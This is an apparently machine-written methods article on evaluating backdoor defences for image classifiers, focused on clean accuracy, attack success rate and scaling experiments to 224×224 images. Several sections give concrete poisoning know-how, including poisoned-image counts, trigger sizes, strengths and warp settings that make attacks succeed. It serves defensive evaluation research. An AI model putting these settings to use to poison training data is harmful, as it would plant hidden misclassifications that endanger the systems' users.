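# Evaluating backdoor-robust training on high-resolution images: clean accuracy and attack success rate

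## Backdoors in image classifiers and how defences are scored

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "bird" or "truck". It is usually a neural network trained on labelled example images, often many thousands of them and often from unchecked sources. A backdoor attack exploits this by tampering with training so that the finished model behaves normally on ordinary images but gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever an image carries a particular mark, called the trigger. Attackers can also use other methods, such as editing the weights of a finished model, but the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes poisoning the training data as the most studied route.

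Backdoor-robust training is an attempt to train a sound classifier on poisoned data. Researchers score it by clean accuracy, which is accuracy on ordinary images, and attack success rate, which is how often the trigger still works. Most published scores are for very small images.

### How poisoning works

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 50,000 training photographs, each only 32×32 pixels, in ten classes. Suppose an attacker wants to be able to make a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 label any picture "bird". The attacker picks a few training photographs at random, paints a black-and-white pattern of 3×3 pixels into a corner of each, and changes their labels to "bird". A photograph of a truck, for instance, may now have a patterned corner and the label "bird".

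Whoever trains on this collection follows the usual procedure. A loss function measures how far the network's predictions are from the labels, and an optimiser adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss. The corner pattern predicts "bird" every time it appears, while the truck's wheels and cab don't help, so the network learns to link the pattern to the class as well as learning what birds look like. After training, the attacker stamps the same pattern on a new photograph of a ship or a cat, and the model classifies it as "bird". *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Tsipras, Turner and Mądry, 2019) reproduced this attack on CIFAR-10 with just 75 altered photographs, a poisoning rate of 0.15%.

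A backdoor needs so few poisoned images because the link between the trigger and the target label is much easier to learn than the real task. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks in turn and tracked the loss on poisoned and clean images separately. The loss fell faster on the poisoned images for all nine attacks, and for six of them it was almost zero after two passes through the data.

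In *BadNets*, the best-known demonstration, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained road sign detectors on images in which stop signs with a sticker about the size of a Post-it note were labelled as speed limit signs. For each of the three stickers they tried, the detector misread more than 90% of the stop signs that had it. Average accuracy on unmarked signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for a detector trained without the backdoor. They then photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow Post-it on it, and the detector labelled it a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

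### The attacks that recur

Evaluations of defences commonly use four kinds of attack, which differ mainly in how they alter the image. In the simplest, known as *BadNets*, the attacker adds a small fixed patch to the image and changes its label.

Blended attacks spread the trigger over the whole picture by mixing in a second image, the overlay, faintly enough that a person may overlook it. Each pixel becomes (1 − λ) times its old value plus λ times the overlay's value, where λ is typically 0.1. Chen, Liu and colleagues introduced the idea in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), which studied face recognition. They added about 50 poisoned images to a training set of some 600,000 and achieved an attack success rate above 90%.

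*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) uses a slight warp of the image as its trigger, rather than an added pattern. It draws random shifts for a coarse grid of points, interpolates them smoothly across the image, and moves every pixel by the resulting small amount. Every poisoned image gets the same warp. In the paper's user study, people mistook 38.6% of the warped images for genuine ones, compared with at most 8.7% for each of four older kinds of trigger.

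All three are normally dirty-label attacks, in which the attacker changes the label as well as the picture. Anyone who looks at the truck labelled "bird" can see that something is wrong. Tsipras and colleagues showed that a small trusted dataset is enough to find some of these images. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted photographs, applied it to a CIFAR-10 training set containing 100 poisoned images, and looked at the 300 or so images whose labels fitted worst. About 20 of the poisoned images were among them.

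A clean-label attack avoids this by altering only images that already belong to the target class. Stamping the patch on correctly labelled birds does not work well on its own, because the network can recognise them by their beaks and feathers without using the patch. Even when Tsipras and colleagues stamped a quarter of the target class, the attack exceeded a 50% success rate for only one of the ten possible target classes. Their label-consistent attack first makes the bird harder for a network to recognise, for example by adding a faint perturbation computed to mislead another classifier, and then adds the patch. A person still sees a bird, but the network must rely on the patch to label it correctly. With 75 such images, the attack exceeded 50% success for half of the classes. *Narcissus* (2022) describes a clean-label attack that alters only 0.05% of the training set and, unlike earlier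 ones, does not require knowledge of the other classes' training images.

### Who controls what

A defence makes sense only against a stated threat model, which describes what the attacker can do. Work on backdoor-robust training usually uses the one in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2022). The attacker can change the training set at will but cannot change the network's design, the loss function or any other part of training. The defender can run the training in any way. A company that collects pictures from the web or buys them from a supplier is in the defender's position.

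Li and colleagues also assume that the defender does not know how many images the attacker has altered, if any, or how the altered images are distributed. When there is no attack, a method that discards suspicious images loses good training data.

The original BadNets and WaNet papers assume that the attacker trains the model and hands it over finished, so the victim has no training run to protect. Evaluations of robust training use the same triggers but have the defender train the model. This change is trivial for BadNets. For WaNet, Huang and colleagues noticed that the published attack changed only the data anyway, and rewrote its code as a pure poisoning attack. A result "against WaNet" in this literature therefore usually concerns the warping trigger, not the stronger attacker that Nguyen and Tran described.

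Papers differ most on whether the defender also has some images known to be clean. Huang and colleagues assume none. The method in *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (2023) starts with a few trusted images of each class and uses them to begin sorting the rest. Other defences need many more. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) reports that defences relying on clean data typically need around 5% of the training set. That is 2,500 images for CIFAR-10 and roughly 64,000 for ImageNet-1K, which has about 1.28 million training images, and someone would have to verify that each one is clean. Defences that are allowed different amounts of clean data are not directly comparable, so a table that ranks them side by side should mark the difference.

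Robust training also differs from post-training defence, which tries to find or remove a backdoor in a finished model, for instance by pruning suspicious neurons or training further on clean images. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, covered 183 papers and classed nearly 60% of the defences as post-training and 33% as acting during training. Methods that clean the data before training were rare. They count as robust training here because they too take in possibly poisoned data and are meant to produce a model that never acquires the backdoor. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), from Li and colleagues, is a method that acts during training. It uses the early drop in loss to pick out a small set of likely poisoned images, then trains the network to unlearn them.

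### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

A defender wants high clean accuracy (CA) and a low attack success rate (ASR). CA is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. Some papers call it benign accuracy, natural accuracy or ACC. ASR is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target class, excluding images that already belong to that class.

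Only someone who knows the trigger can compute the attack success rate (ASR). In a real deployment, the defender has a set of held-out test images and can measure only clean accuracy. ASR is therefore measured in laboratory experiments, where the evaluator acts as both attacker and defender.

High clean accuracy alone is no evidence of safety, because a working backdoor barely affects it. Abad and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121, a common network design, on ImageNet-1K with no defence. Its clean accuracy was 69.57% without an attack and 69.41% with a Blended attack in the data, a difference too small to raise suspicion, yet the attacked model assigned 89.79% of triggered images to the attacker's class. Gu and colleagues had drawn the same lesson from handwritten digits eight years earlier, and warned that testing on clean validation images cannot expose the attack. Extreme poisoning is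 an exception. When Tsipras and colleagues poisoned every image of the target class, the model relied so completely on the trigger patch that it misclassified the whole class without it.

A low ASR is just as easy to misread. A network that does no better than guessing after training may never predict the attacker's class, simply because it predicts some other class for every image. In the ImageNet-1K experiments of Abad and colleagues, models trained with ABL at a poisoning rate of 0.5% had an average ASR of 0.0%, the best possible score, but their clean accuracy was only 0.2%, close to the 0.1% expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes.

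The ASR of such a collapsed model is almost meaningless, whether high or low. At a poisoning rate of 20%, the same method had a clean accuracy of 0.1% and an ASR of 100%, and at 5% the ASR was 33.3%. Each collapsed network probably assigns every image to a single class. The ASR is then 100% if that class is the target and zero otherwise, so the average would be 33.3% if one run in three collapsed to the target class.

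Clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) must come from the same model and be reported together, alongside both numbers for an undefended baseline, which is the same network trained on the same poisoned data with no defence. Without the baseline, a reader cannot tell whether a low ASR is due to the defence or to an attack that never worked. Many papers don't report both metrics. Abad and colleagues found that about 65% of the defence papers at AI conferences and 80% at security conferences report ASR, while only 48% and 39%, respectively, report clean accuracy. Some of those papers concern detectors, for which other measures are more natural, but the gap between the two reporting rates is wide.

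### Resolution, class count and dataset size

Datasets differ in size in at least three ways, namely the number of pixels per image, the number of classes and the number of training images, though people in the field often speak of moving from "small" to "large" datasets as one step. The table lists some datasets from the experiments of Nguyen and Tran (the figures in the first three rows) and of Huang and colleagues (the two subsets), with ImageNet-1K for comparison.

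| Dataset | Pixels | Classes | Training images | Average per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 32×32 | 10 | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 32×32 | 43 | 39,252 | 913 |
| CelebA (faces) | 64×64 | 8 | 202,599 | 25,325 |
| VGGFace2 subset (faces) | 224×224 | 30 | 9,051 | 302 |
| ImageNet subset (objects) | 224×224 | 30 | 38,939 | 1,298 |
| ImageNet-1K (objects) | 224×224 | 1,000 | about 1.28 million | about 1,280 |

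GTSRB and the ImageNet subset have nearly the same number of images. GTSRB has more classes, but each ImageNet image has 49 times as many pixels. CelebA has the second-largest number of images and the fewest classes. The full ImageNet-1K has the same resolution and number of images per class as the subset, but more than thirty times as many images and classes.

Image resolution determines how much of the picture a trigger covers. A 3×3 patch covers almost 1% of a CIFAR-10 image but only about 0.02% of a 224×224 image, so evaluators have to rescale triggers. The number of classes determines the accuracy of random guessing. It also limits clean-label attacks, which can poison no more images than the target class contains. With ten equal classes the limit is 10% of the data, and with 1,000 it is 0.1%, which is why Abad and colleagues could not match the poisoning rates of the other attacks with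 their clean-label attack on ImageNet-1K. Dataset size determines how many images a given poisoning rate represents. The 0.15% rate that amounted to 75 images on CIFAR-10 would be about 1,900 on ImageNet-1K, more than an entire class. Chen and colleagues succeeded with 50 poisoned images in 600,000, which suggests that the poisoning rate alone is a poor guide to an attack's strength.

The distinction matters because defences are tested far more often on small images than on large ones. Abad and colleagues found that over 73% of defences had been tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of tiny handwritten digits, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K. Li and colleagues reported that ABL achieved almost the same clean accuracy as training on clean data, with ASR close to random guessing, but on ImageNet-1K it produced the collapsed models described above. Abad and colleagues ran every defence with its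 default settings, so poor tuning may partly explain the difference.

An evaluation at high resolution therefore has to test whether a method, given 224×224 images that an attacker may have poisoned, lowers the attack success rate to that of a clean model while keeping clean accuracy close to the undefended baseline. If a method succeeds at 32×32 but fails at 224×224, the harder task is to find out whether the resolution, the classes, the number of images or something else in the set-up caused the failure.

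## Choosing a high-resolution dataset

Moving from CIFAR-100 to ImageNet-1K multiplies the pixels in each image by 49, the classes by 10 and the training images by about 26. If a defence then fails, the evaluator can't tell which change was responsible. A better choice of datasets can separate some of these causes. The choice also determines how many experiments the evaluator can run.

### The candidates

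The table compares nine datasets. The figures for Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, come from the TensorFlow dataset catalogue. The two 30-class subsets come from Huang and colleagues. The ImageNet-100 row describes the version that *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used to test a new clean-label attack.

| Dataset | Pixels | Classes | Training images | Test images | Training images per class (average) |
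|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32×32 | 10 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 32×32 | 100 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 500 |
| GTSRB | 32×32 | 43 | 39,209 | 12,630 | 912 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64×64 | 200 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 500 |
| Imagenette | 224×224 | 10 | 9,469 | 3,925 | 947 |
| ImageNet subset | 224×224 | 30 | 38,939 | 1,500 | 1,298 |
| VGGFace2 subset | 224×224 | 30 | 9,051 | 2,263 | 302 |
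| ImageNet-100 | 224×224 | 100 | 129,395 | 5,000 | 1,294 |
| ImageNet-1K | 224×224 | 1,000 | about 1.28 million | 50,000 | about 1,280 |

The pixel column gives the usual size of the images fed to the model. ImageNet's original photographs vary in size and are around 500 pixels across, according to *Training a State-of-the-Art Model*, a fast.ai textbook chapter. Researchers normally test on ImageNet's 50 validation images per class because the organisers never released the test set's labels, and the test figure for ImageNet-100 assumes this practice. For GTSRB, the table gives the official training count, which is slightly below the 39,252 that Nguyen and Tran list.

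The three 32×32 datasets are useful for debugging and for comparison with published results. Comparing CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 also gives some idea of how the number of classes affects a defence, although CIFAR-100 has only a tenth as many images per class. Tiny ImageNet has even more classes, but its images have less than a tenth of the pixels of a 224×224 image, so it cannot replace a high-resolution test.

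Imagenette has ten classes, like CIFAR-10, but its images are full resolution. The fast.ai chapter says such a set was needed because results on small datasets did not carry over well to ImageNet, and training on ImageNet took days. Imagenette's classes, such as church, parachute and garbage truck, were chosen to be easy to tell apart, so it is a poor test of fine distinctions. It also has only a fifth as many images per class as CIFAR-10. An evaluator who wants to vary resolution alone can shrink Imagenette to 32×32 and train on both versions. The large version should start from the full-size files rather than the copies whose shorter side has been reduced to 160 pixels, because enlarging those to 224 adds no detail.

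The VGGFace2 subset has far fewer images per class than the 30-class ImageNet subset, and all its classes are human faces. A method that fails on it may depend on plentiful data or on classes that look very different, but the failure alone would not show which. Only ImageNet-1K tests whether a method works with 1,000 classes and more than a million images.

Class size limits how many images a clean-label attack can poison, and this limit already matters with 100 classes. On ImageNet-100, Yang, Huang and colleagues poisoned 520 of the 1,300 images in the target class, which is 40% of the class but only 0.4% of the dataset. Huang and colleagues ran a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 2.5%, which poisoned a quarter of the target class. The same rate on their 30-class subset would poison three quarters of it. For clean-label attacks, a paper should therefore report the poisoned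 share of the target class as well as the overall rate.

### What "ImageNet" and "large-scale" refer to

Published descriptions of these datasets are inconsistent. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2025) test their training-time defence, HARVEY, on Tiny ImageNet, which they call large-scale. The description is fair compared with CIFAR-10, because Tiny ImageNet has twice as many training images and twenty times as many classes, but it would mislead a reader who takes "large-scale ImageNet" to mean large photographs.

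Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a post-training defence on 12 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, keeping the images at 224×224. In the supplement to *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, they explain that experiments on all of ImageNet would be "computationally prohibitive". They also sampled 100 of Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes. This subset is easy to confuse with ImageNet-100 because both have 100 classes, but its images are 64×64.

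Huang and colleagues label the columns for their 30-class subset "ImageNet" and give its size in an appendix. The number of classes strongly affects what counts as a good score. On poisoned versions of the 30-class subset, an undefended ResNet-18, a small standard network, had a clean accuracy of 80–82%. The same architecture, also undefended and attacked, reached about 70% on Yang, Huang and colleagues' ImageNet-100 and 64–65% on ImageNet-1K in most of Abad and colleagues' experiments. The training recipes differed too, but a clean accuracy of 75% on "ImageNet" could clearly be a loss in one paper and implausibly high in another.

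### What defence papers have used

The survey by Abad and colleagues shows how rare the larger datasets are. They manually reviewed papers on backdoor defences published between 2018 and 2025 at nine leading conferences, four on security (S&P, USENIX Security, NDSS and CCS) and five on AI (ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS, CVPR and AAAI), and recorded the datasets, attacks and metrics in each paper. This gave them 181 papers, to which they added the papers on STRIP and Fine-Pruning, two defences that others often use for comparison. The survey leaves out journals and other conferences, and it predates NeurIPS 2025.

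Abad and colleagues give two versions of their best-known figure. In the introduction, they write that over 73% of defences "are evaluated on" MNIST or CIFAR-10, and in the conclusion that 73% evaluate "only on" those two. The second claim is much stronger and does not fit their own data. They found that most papers test a defence on three datasets, so those papers must use at least one dataset besides MNIST and CIFAR-10. Even if "most" means only that three is the most common number, it is hard to believe that 73% use those two alone.

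*Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (Jin, Sun and Rinard, 2023) focused on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. Zhao and Wressnegger used CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet, and Huang and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and two sets of 224×224 images. All three papers fit the introduction's wording but not the conclusion's. The introduction's version, that about three quarters of the defences were tested on at least one of the two small datasets, is the one to cite. The share tested on nothing else must be lower. Some of the 183 papers deal with text and other kinds of data, so the share of image papers that used at least one of the two datasets is probably higher than 73%.

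The survey's figure of about 20% for ImageNet-1K may also overstate the share of papers that used all 1,000 classes, because whoever recorded the dataset names could easily have entered a 30-class subset labelled "ImageNet" as the full benchmark.

### Selecting the classes

Huang and colleagues chose their 30 classes at random, and Yang, Xu and colleagues chose their 12 the same way. Random selection prevents authors from choosing classes that happen to suit their method, but small random draws vary in difficulty. More than a hundred of ImageNet's classes are dog breeds, so one draw of 12 may include four of them and another may include none.

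Yang, Huang and colleagues used the first 100 ImageNet classes in alphabetical order. This rule is easy to repeat but does not give a random sample. If they sorted by the code names of ImageNet's folders, the 100 classes are all animals, from tench to goose. Other papers use the name "ImageNet-100" for different selections of classes.

Imagenette and its sibling Imagewoof, which consists of ten dog breeds, show how much the choice of classes matters. On the public leaderboards for 256-pixel images and 200 passes through the data, the best accuracy is about 95% for Imagenette and 90% for Imagewoof. The two have the same number of classes and almost the same number of images, so running a defence on both is an easy way to test whether it performs worse when classes look alike.

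A paper that uses a subset should list the class identifiers and use the same classes for every defence. If the budget allows, repeating the main comparison on two or three random draws of classes will show whether the defences' ranking depends on which classes were chosen. Small test sets also increase sampling error.

### Resizing before or after adding the trigger

ImageNet photographs have to be resized, and the trigger can be added before or after resizing. Huang and colleagues resized every photograph to 224×224 and then added the trigger. Their patch attack used a 32×32 logo, which covered 2% of every image. If they had added the logo to an original photograph 500 pixels square, resizing would have shrunk it to about 14×14 pixels, or 0.4% of the image. On a photograph 1,000 pixels square, it would have shrunk to about 7×7. The order of the two steps can therefore affect how strong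 an attack is and how much its strength varies from image to image.

Shrinking an image damages fine trigger patterns most, because it blends neighbouring pixels. The trigger of Yang, Huang and colleagues makes alternate pixels slightly lighter and darker, like a chessboard, so shrinking would cancel out most of it. Cropping can do similar damage to a patch. Evaluators commonly prepare ImageNet test images by resizing the shorter side to 256 pixels and keeping the central 224×224. If they put a 32×32 patch in the corner before that crop, the crop removes at least three quarters of it.

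Resizing images before adding the trigger gives the attacker an advantage that a real one may not have, because someone who plants poisoned photographs on the web controls the original files but not what the defender does to them later. However, it also makes the trigger the same size in every image, so it is the better choice for the main experiment. The evaluator should save the resized images in a lossless format, since compression can alter a faint trigger, and should resize and add triggers in the same order for training and test images. A second test with triggers added to the original files would show whether the attack survives ordinary processing.

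Random cropping and flipping (data augmentation) are part of the defender's training run, so an attacker who controls only the data must add the trigger before these steps, as Huang and colleagues did.

### Pretrained weights that already know the classes

Many practitioners who have only a few thousand large images use fine-tuning, which means they start from existing weights trained on ImageNet-1K and continue training on their own data. If their data is a subset of ImageNet, the network has already learned the same classes from correctly labelled images.

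Yang, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned three such networks on ImageNet-100. Clean accuracy was 81–83%, compared with about 70% for their ResNet-18 trained from random weights. The pretrained networks were also larger and had different architectures, so the overlap explains only part of the difference. Pretraining did not prevent the backdoor, as the attack success rate was 79–85% with pretraining and 84% without.

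The overlap creates two problems for a test of backdoor-robust training. A defence that supposedly needs no trusted data benefits, through the pretrained weights, from more than a million correctly labelled images. Fine-tuning may also change the signal that the defence relies on. Anti-Backdoor Learning, for example, looks for images that the network learns unusually fast. A network that already recognises trucks may at first have a high loss on a truck labelled "bird", so poisoned images could look hard to learn instead of easy. It is uncertain whether this helps or harms a given defence, but the result may not apply to classes the network has never seen.

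A network with ImageNet-1K weights may have been trained on Imagenette's test images. Imagenette originally had 12,894 training and 500 test images, which matches ImageNet's own split, with 50 validation images for each of the ten classes. In December 2019 its maintainers split the same 13,394 images again, into the 9,469 training and 3,925 test images that TensorFlow now lists as the current version. At least 3,425 of today's test images, or 87%, must therefore come from the old training set, so a network with ImageNet-1K weights is tested mostly on images it was trained on. Imagenette's public leaderboard avoids this problem by accepting only networks trained from random weights.

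The 12-class subset used by Yang, Xu and colleagues may have the same weakness. They split its images about 9:1 into training and test sets. Their accuracies for it in the supplement to *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* are all multiples of 1/1,200, which suggests 1,200 test images. ImageNet has only 600 validation images for 12 classes, so at least half of the test images would come from its training set. They probably used pretrained weights, because their network was a Vision Transformer, a type that usually needs a lot of data, and it reached about 94% accuracy without a defence.

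Random starting weights are the safest choice for the main experiment. An evaluator studying fine-tuning can use classes missing from the pretraining data, such as the people in VGGFace2, or pretrain a network on the ImageNet classes left out of the subset. If overlap with the pretraining data is unavoidable, the test set should contain only ImageNet's official validation images. In every case, the undefended baseline must start from the same weights as the defended model.

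### Combinations for a small and a large budget

For the same network at 224×224, the compute needed for one pass through the data grows roughly with the number of images. A pass through the 30-class ImageNet subset takes about 4 times as much compute as one through Imagenette, ImageNet-100 takes about 14 times as much, and ImageNet-1K about 135 times.

On a small budget, a sensible combination is CIFAR-10, Imagenette at 224×224 and the same Imagenette images shrunk to 32×32. CIFAR-10 has published scores that can be used to check whether the defence is set up correctly. Comparing the two versions of Imagenette isolates the effect of resolution. Three attacks and one attack-free condition, each run with and without the defence and repeated three times, make 24 runs per dataset. With the same number of passes over the data per run, all 24 runs on full-resolution Imagenette process less than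 a fifth as many images as one run on ImageNet-1K. Any money left over is best spent on a random 30-class subset, since ten easy classes are a narrow basis for a claim about large images.

With a larger budget, the evaluation should in any case add the 30-class subset, then a randomly chosen ImageNet-100, the VGGFace2 subset and finally ImageNet-1K with a few selected attacks. Full ImageNet-1K experiments require so much computation that they need a trial run to measure time and memory use. Abad and colleagues needed more than 170 days of computing time for 2,798 successful runs on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. Many of their ImageNet-1K runs hit time limits of 10 or 24 hours, and some runs failed after using more than 300 GB of memory.

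The 30-class subset, ImageNet-100 and ImageNet-1K all have close to 1,300 training images per class at the same resolution, so neither resolution nor a shortage of images per class can explain why a defence works on the 30-class subset but fails on one of the larger datasets. The likely causes are the number of classes, the total number of images, or settings that the evaluator did not adjust for the larger dataset.

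## Making the attack work before testing the defence

Attacks tuned for 32×32 images often fail on larger ones, and an evaluator who does not notice this will credit the defence with the low attack success rate (ASR). An evaluation should therefore start with an undefended run. The ASR of that run is the largest reduction a defence can achieve.

### What a missing baseline hides

Fine-Pruning is a post-training defence that removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images. The experiments on the defence that starts from a few trusted images of each class included it as a comparison, using a clean-label attack on a quarter of the target class. Fine-Pruning had little effect. It lowered the ASR from 99.9% to 92.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 42.8% to 38.3% on an ImageNet subset. The ASR after Fine-Pruning was much lower on the ImageNet subset because the attack was weaker there even without a defence,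 not because Fine-Pruning worked better on larger images.

Some attacks fail even without a defence. Yang, Huang and colleagues ran eight clean-label attacks on ImageNet-100, each with 520 poisoned images and the same limit on pixel changes. Five of them had an undefended ASR below 2%, while clean accuracy stayed near 70%. Any defence, even one that does nothing, would score almost perfectly against those five. The budget suited the Checkerboard attack that they were introducing, so the older attacks might work at 224×224 with more images or stronger triggers. But an evaluator can't assume that the older attacks will work at their published settings.

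The undefended run must also match the defended one in training length and architecture. *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) tested a simple attack on ImageNet-1K that gave each of the 1,000 classes its own random patch. The network learned the patches only after about 70 passes through the data. A defence that stopped training after 60 passes would appear to block this attack even if it did nothing else. Architecture can affect ASR just as much. With 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, Checkerboard had an ASR of 95.7% on a ResNet-18 but 35.8% on a small Vision Transformer.

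A second baseline, a model trained on clean data, shows how often the trigger misleads a network that has no backdoor. The Checkerboard trigger misled such a model on 5.2% of CIFAR-10 images and 0.01% of ImageNet-100 images. A defence that brings the ASR down to that level has removed the whole increase caused by poisoning.

### Rescaling patches and warps

A 3×3-pixel patch covers 0.88% of a 32×32 image but only 0.018% of a 224×224 one. Covering the same share of the larger image requires a 21×21-pixel patch.

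Huang and colleagues used a 2×2 square that covered 0.39% of a CIFAR-10 image and a 32×32 logo that covered 2.04% of an image in their ImageNet subset, about five times the share. Without a defence, the attack was still weaker on the larger images, with an ASR of 90.5% compared with 100% on CIFAR-10.

Random cropping may be one reason the attack is weak. ImageNet training recipes usually cut a random piece out of each image and enlarge it to full size. A randomly placed square crop with half the image's area misses a 32×32 patch in the corner about three times in four. CIFAR-10 recipes usually shift the image by only a few pixels. Before blaming the patch's size, an evaluator should check how often the patch is still there in a sample of cropped training images.

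WaNet, which interpolates its warp from a grid of random shifts, needed a bigger change. On CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues used the original 4×4 grid with a warping strength of 0.5 and got an ASR of 98.6%. On the ImageNet subset, they doubled the strength to 1 and tried several grids.

| Grid | Noise mode | Clean accuracy | Undefended ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | off | 78.31% | 6.87% |
| 32×32 | off | 77.64% | 14.98% |
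| 128×128 | off | 81.29% | 91.69% |
| 224×224 | off | 80.98% | 96.22% |
| 224×224 | on | 79.37% | 31.72% |

Scaling the grid in proportion to the image did not make the attack work. A 32×32 grid on a 224×224 image has one point for every 7 pixels, slightly denser than a 4×4 grid on a 32×32 image, yet the ASR was only 15%. The attack became effective when the grid was nearly as fine as the image. Strength mattered less. With the 224×224 grid, the ASR was still 80% at a strength of 0.4.

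The last row shows the effect of WaNet's noise mode, which the original attack uses. Noise mode adds training images with other random warps and correct labels, so that the network learns to react to one particular warp. Restoring it cut the ASR by two thirds, so Huang and colleagues left it off.

This ImageNet version of WaNet is therefore quite different from the CIFAR-10 version. Each pixel has its own grid point, so no interpolation is needed and the smooth warp becomes a fine jitter. Without the noise mode, the network may also react to similar warps that the attacker never chose. Papers that report results against WaNet at 224×224 should state the grid size, warping strength and noise setting.

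### Whether larger images need stronger triggers

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, had similar trouble with Imagenette at 224×224 and concluded that high-resolution images usually need more visible triggers. The small patch that had worked on CIFAR-10 was too weak to implant a backdoor, so they replaced it with a browser logo and raised the poisoning rate from 0.3% to 1%. A faint cartoon overlay was also too weak for one of their attacks, and they replaced it with random noise.

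Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Dispersed Pixel Perturbation-based Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger for Image Classifier Models*, argue the opposite: a larger image has room for a longer trigger, so each pixel needs to change less. Their trigger raises or lowers each pixel value by a small amount m, following a random pattern of plus and minus signs. A simple detector can multiply every pixel value by its sign in the pattern and add up the results. The trigger adds m to this sum for each of the M pixel values, or mM in total. The picture itself adds a random amount whose typical size is √(CM), where C is the average squared pixel value. With the detection threshold halfway between the triggered and the clean average, the detector recognises a triggered image with probability

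Φ( (m/2) · √(M/C) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The strength needed for a given success rate therefore falls with the square root of M. An image with 49 times as many pixels needs only a seventh of the strength.

Wang and colleagues calculate that an ASR of 99.9% requires a strength of at least 2.94 on CIFAR-10 and 0.12 on 224×224 traffic signs, on a scale from 0 to 255. About a factor of 7 of this drop comes from the extra pixels. The other factor of 3.5 comes from a coarser pattern, in which each random sign fills a block of 14×14 pixels instead of 4×4.

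The experiments did not test that prediction. They used a strength of 4 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on the traffic signs, and 3 is 25 times the calculated minimum of 0.12. A change of 0.12 would be lost in an ordinary image file, which stores pixel values as whole numbers. With 5% of the training images poisoned, the ASR was 95–98% on CIFAR-10 and 97–99% on the traffic signs. A faint trigger can therefore work at 224×224, but these results do not show that it can be much fainter on larger images.

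The derivation also assumes that pixels are independent. In photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, so a coarse pattern is harder to distinguish from natural areas of light and shade. The derivation gives a formula for the best detector, but a network may not learn that detector from a limited number of poisoned images.

The two views mostly concern different triggers. Extra pixels don't help a small patch, so it has to grow with the image. They can help a trigger that covers the whole image if, like random noise, it looks unlike ordinary image content. Cartoons and smooth warps resemble the shapes and edges already in photographs, which would explain why Qi and colleagues had to give up the cartoon and why WaNet needed such a fine grid. Huang and colleagues also used a cartoon overlay on CIFAR-10 and random noise on ImageNet.

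Checkerboard is a good test of this explanation, because Yang, Huang and colleagues designed it to be as unlike natural images as possible. They score a pattern δ of strength α by

(α²/2) · δᵀΣ⁻¹δ,

where Σ describes how pixel values vary together in natural images. The score is high when a pattern changes the image in ways that photographs rarely vary. In a simple model where each pixel tends to resemble its four neighbours, the highest score goes to the chessboard pattern. Its score grows roughly in proportion to the number of pixels, so by this measure a trigger one seventh as strong should do at 224×224.

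The results went the other way.

| Dataset | Poisoned images | Strength | Undefended ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 10/255 | 95.72% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 10/255 | 96.39% |
| ImageNet-100 | 520 | 16/255 | 83.76% |

Yang, Huang and colleagues attribute the gap between CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100 to the larger images in ImageNet-100 and their richer texture. Resizing during training may also weaken the pattern. The number of classes cannot explain the gap, because it is the same in both datasets.

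The attack on ImageNet-100 was also sensitive to its settings. Using 460 poisoned images instead of 520 reduced the ASR from 84% to 59%. Lowering the trigger strength to 12/255 while keeping all 520 images reduced it to 50%. An evaluator who uses slightly fewer poisoned images or a slightly weaker trigger may end up with a much weaker attack.

On present evidence, a faint whole-image trigger works at 224×224 when the attacker can relabel a few per cent of the data, as in the traffic sign experiments. A clean-label attacker with a few hundred images needs a stronger trigger on large images than on small ones, even if the pattern is chosen to stand out.

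The evaluator can start with a trigger scaled in proportion to the image and strengthen it until the ASR without a defence is high, say above 90%. The evaluator should then keep these settings fixed for every defence. If the attack never reaches that level, the evaluator should say so and report the ASR it did reach.

A stronger trigger at test time can also help. When Yang, Huang and colleagues raised the trigger strength from 16/255 to 24/255 only on the test images, the ASR on ImageNet-100 rose from 84% to 98%. The training data, and so the defender's task, stayed the same. Testing with a stronger trigger makes it easier to detect a backdoor that a defence has weakened but not removed, as long as the clean model is also tested with that trigger.

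### How far the poisoning budget goes

A clean-label attack can poison at most one whole class, which is 10% of CIFAR-10, 1% of CIFAR-100 and about 0.1% of ImageNet-1K. The practical limit is lower, because the model still has to recognise the class without the trigger. The 520 images that Checkerboard used on ImageNet-100 would be 0.04% of ImageNet-1K.

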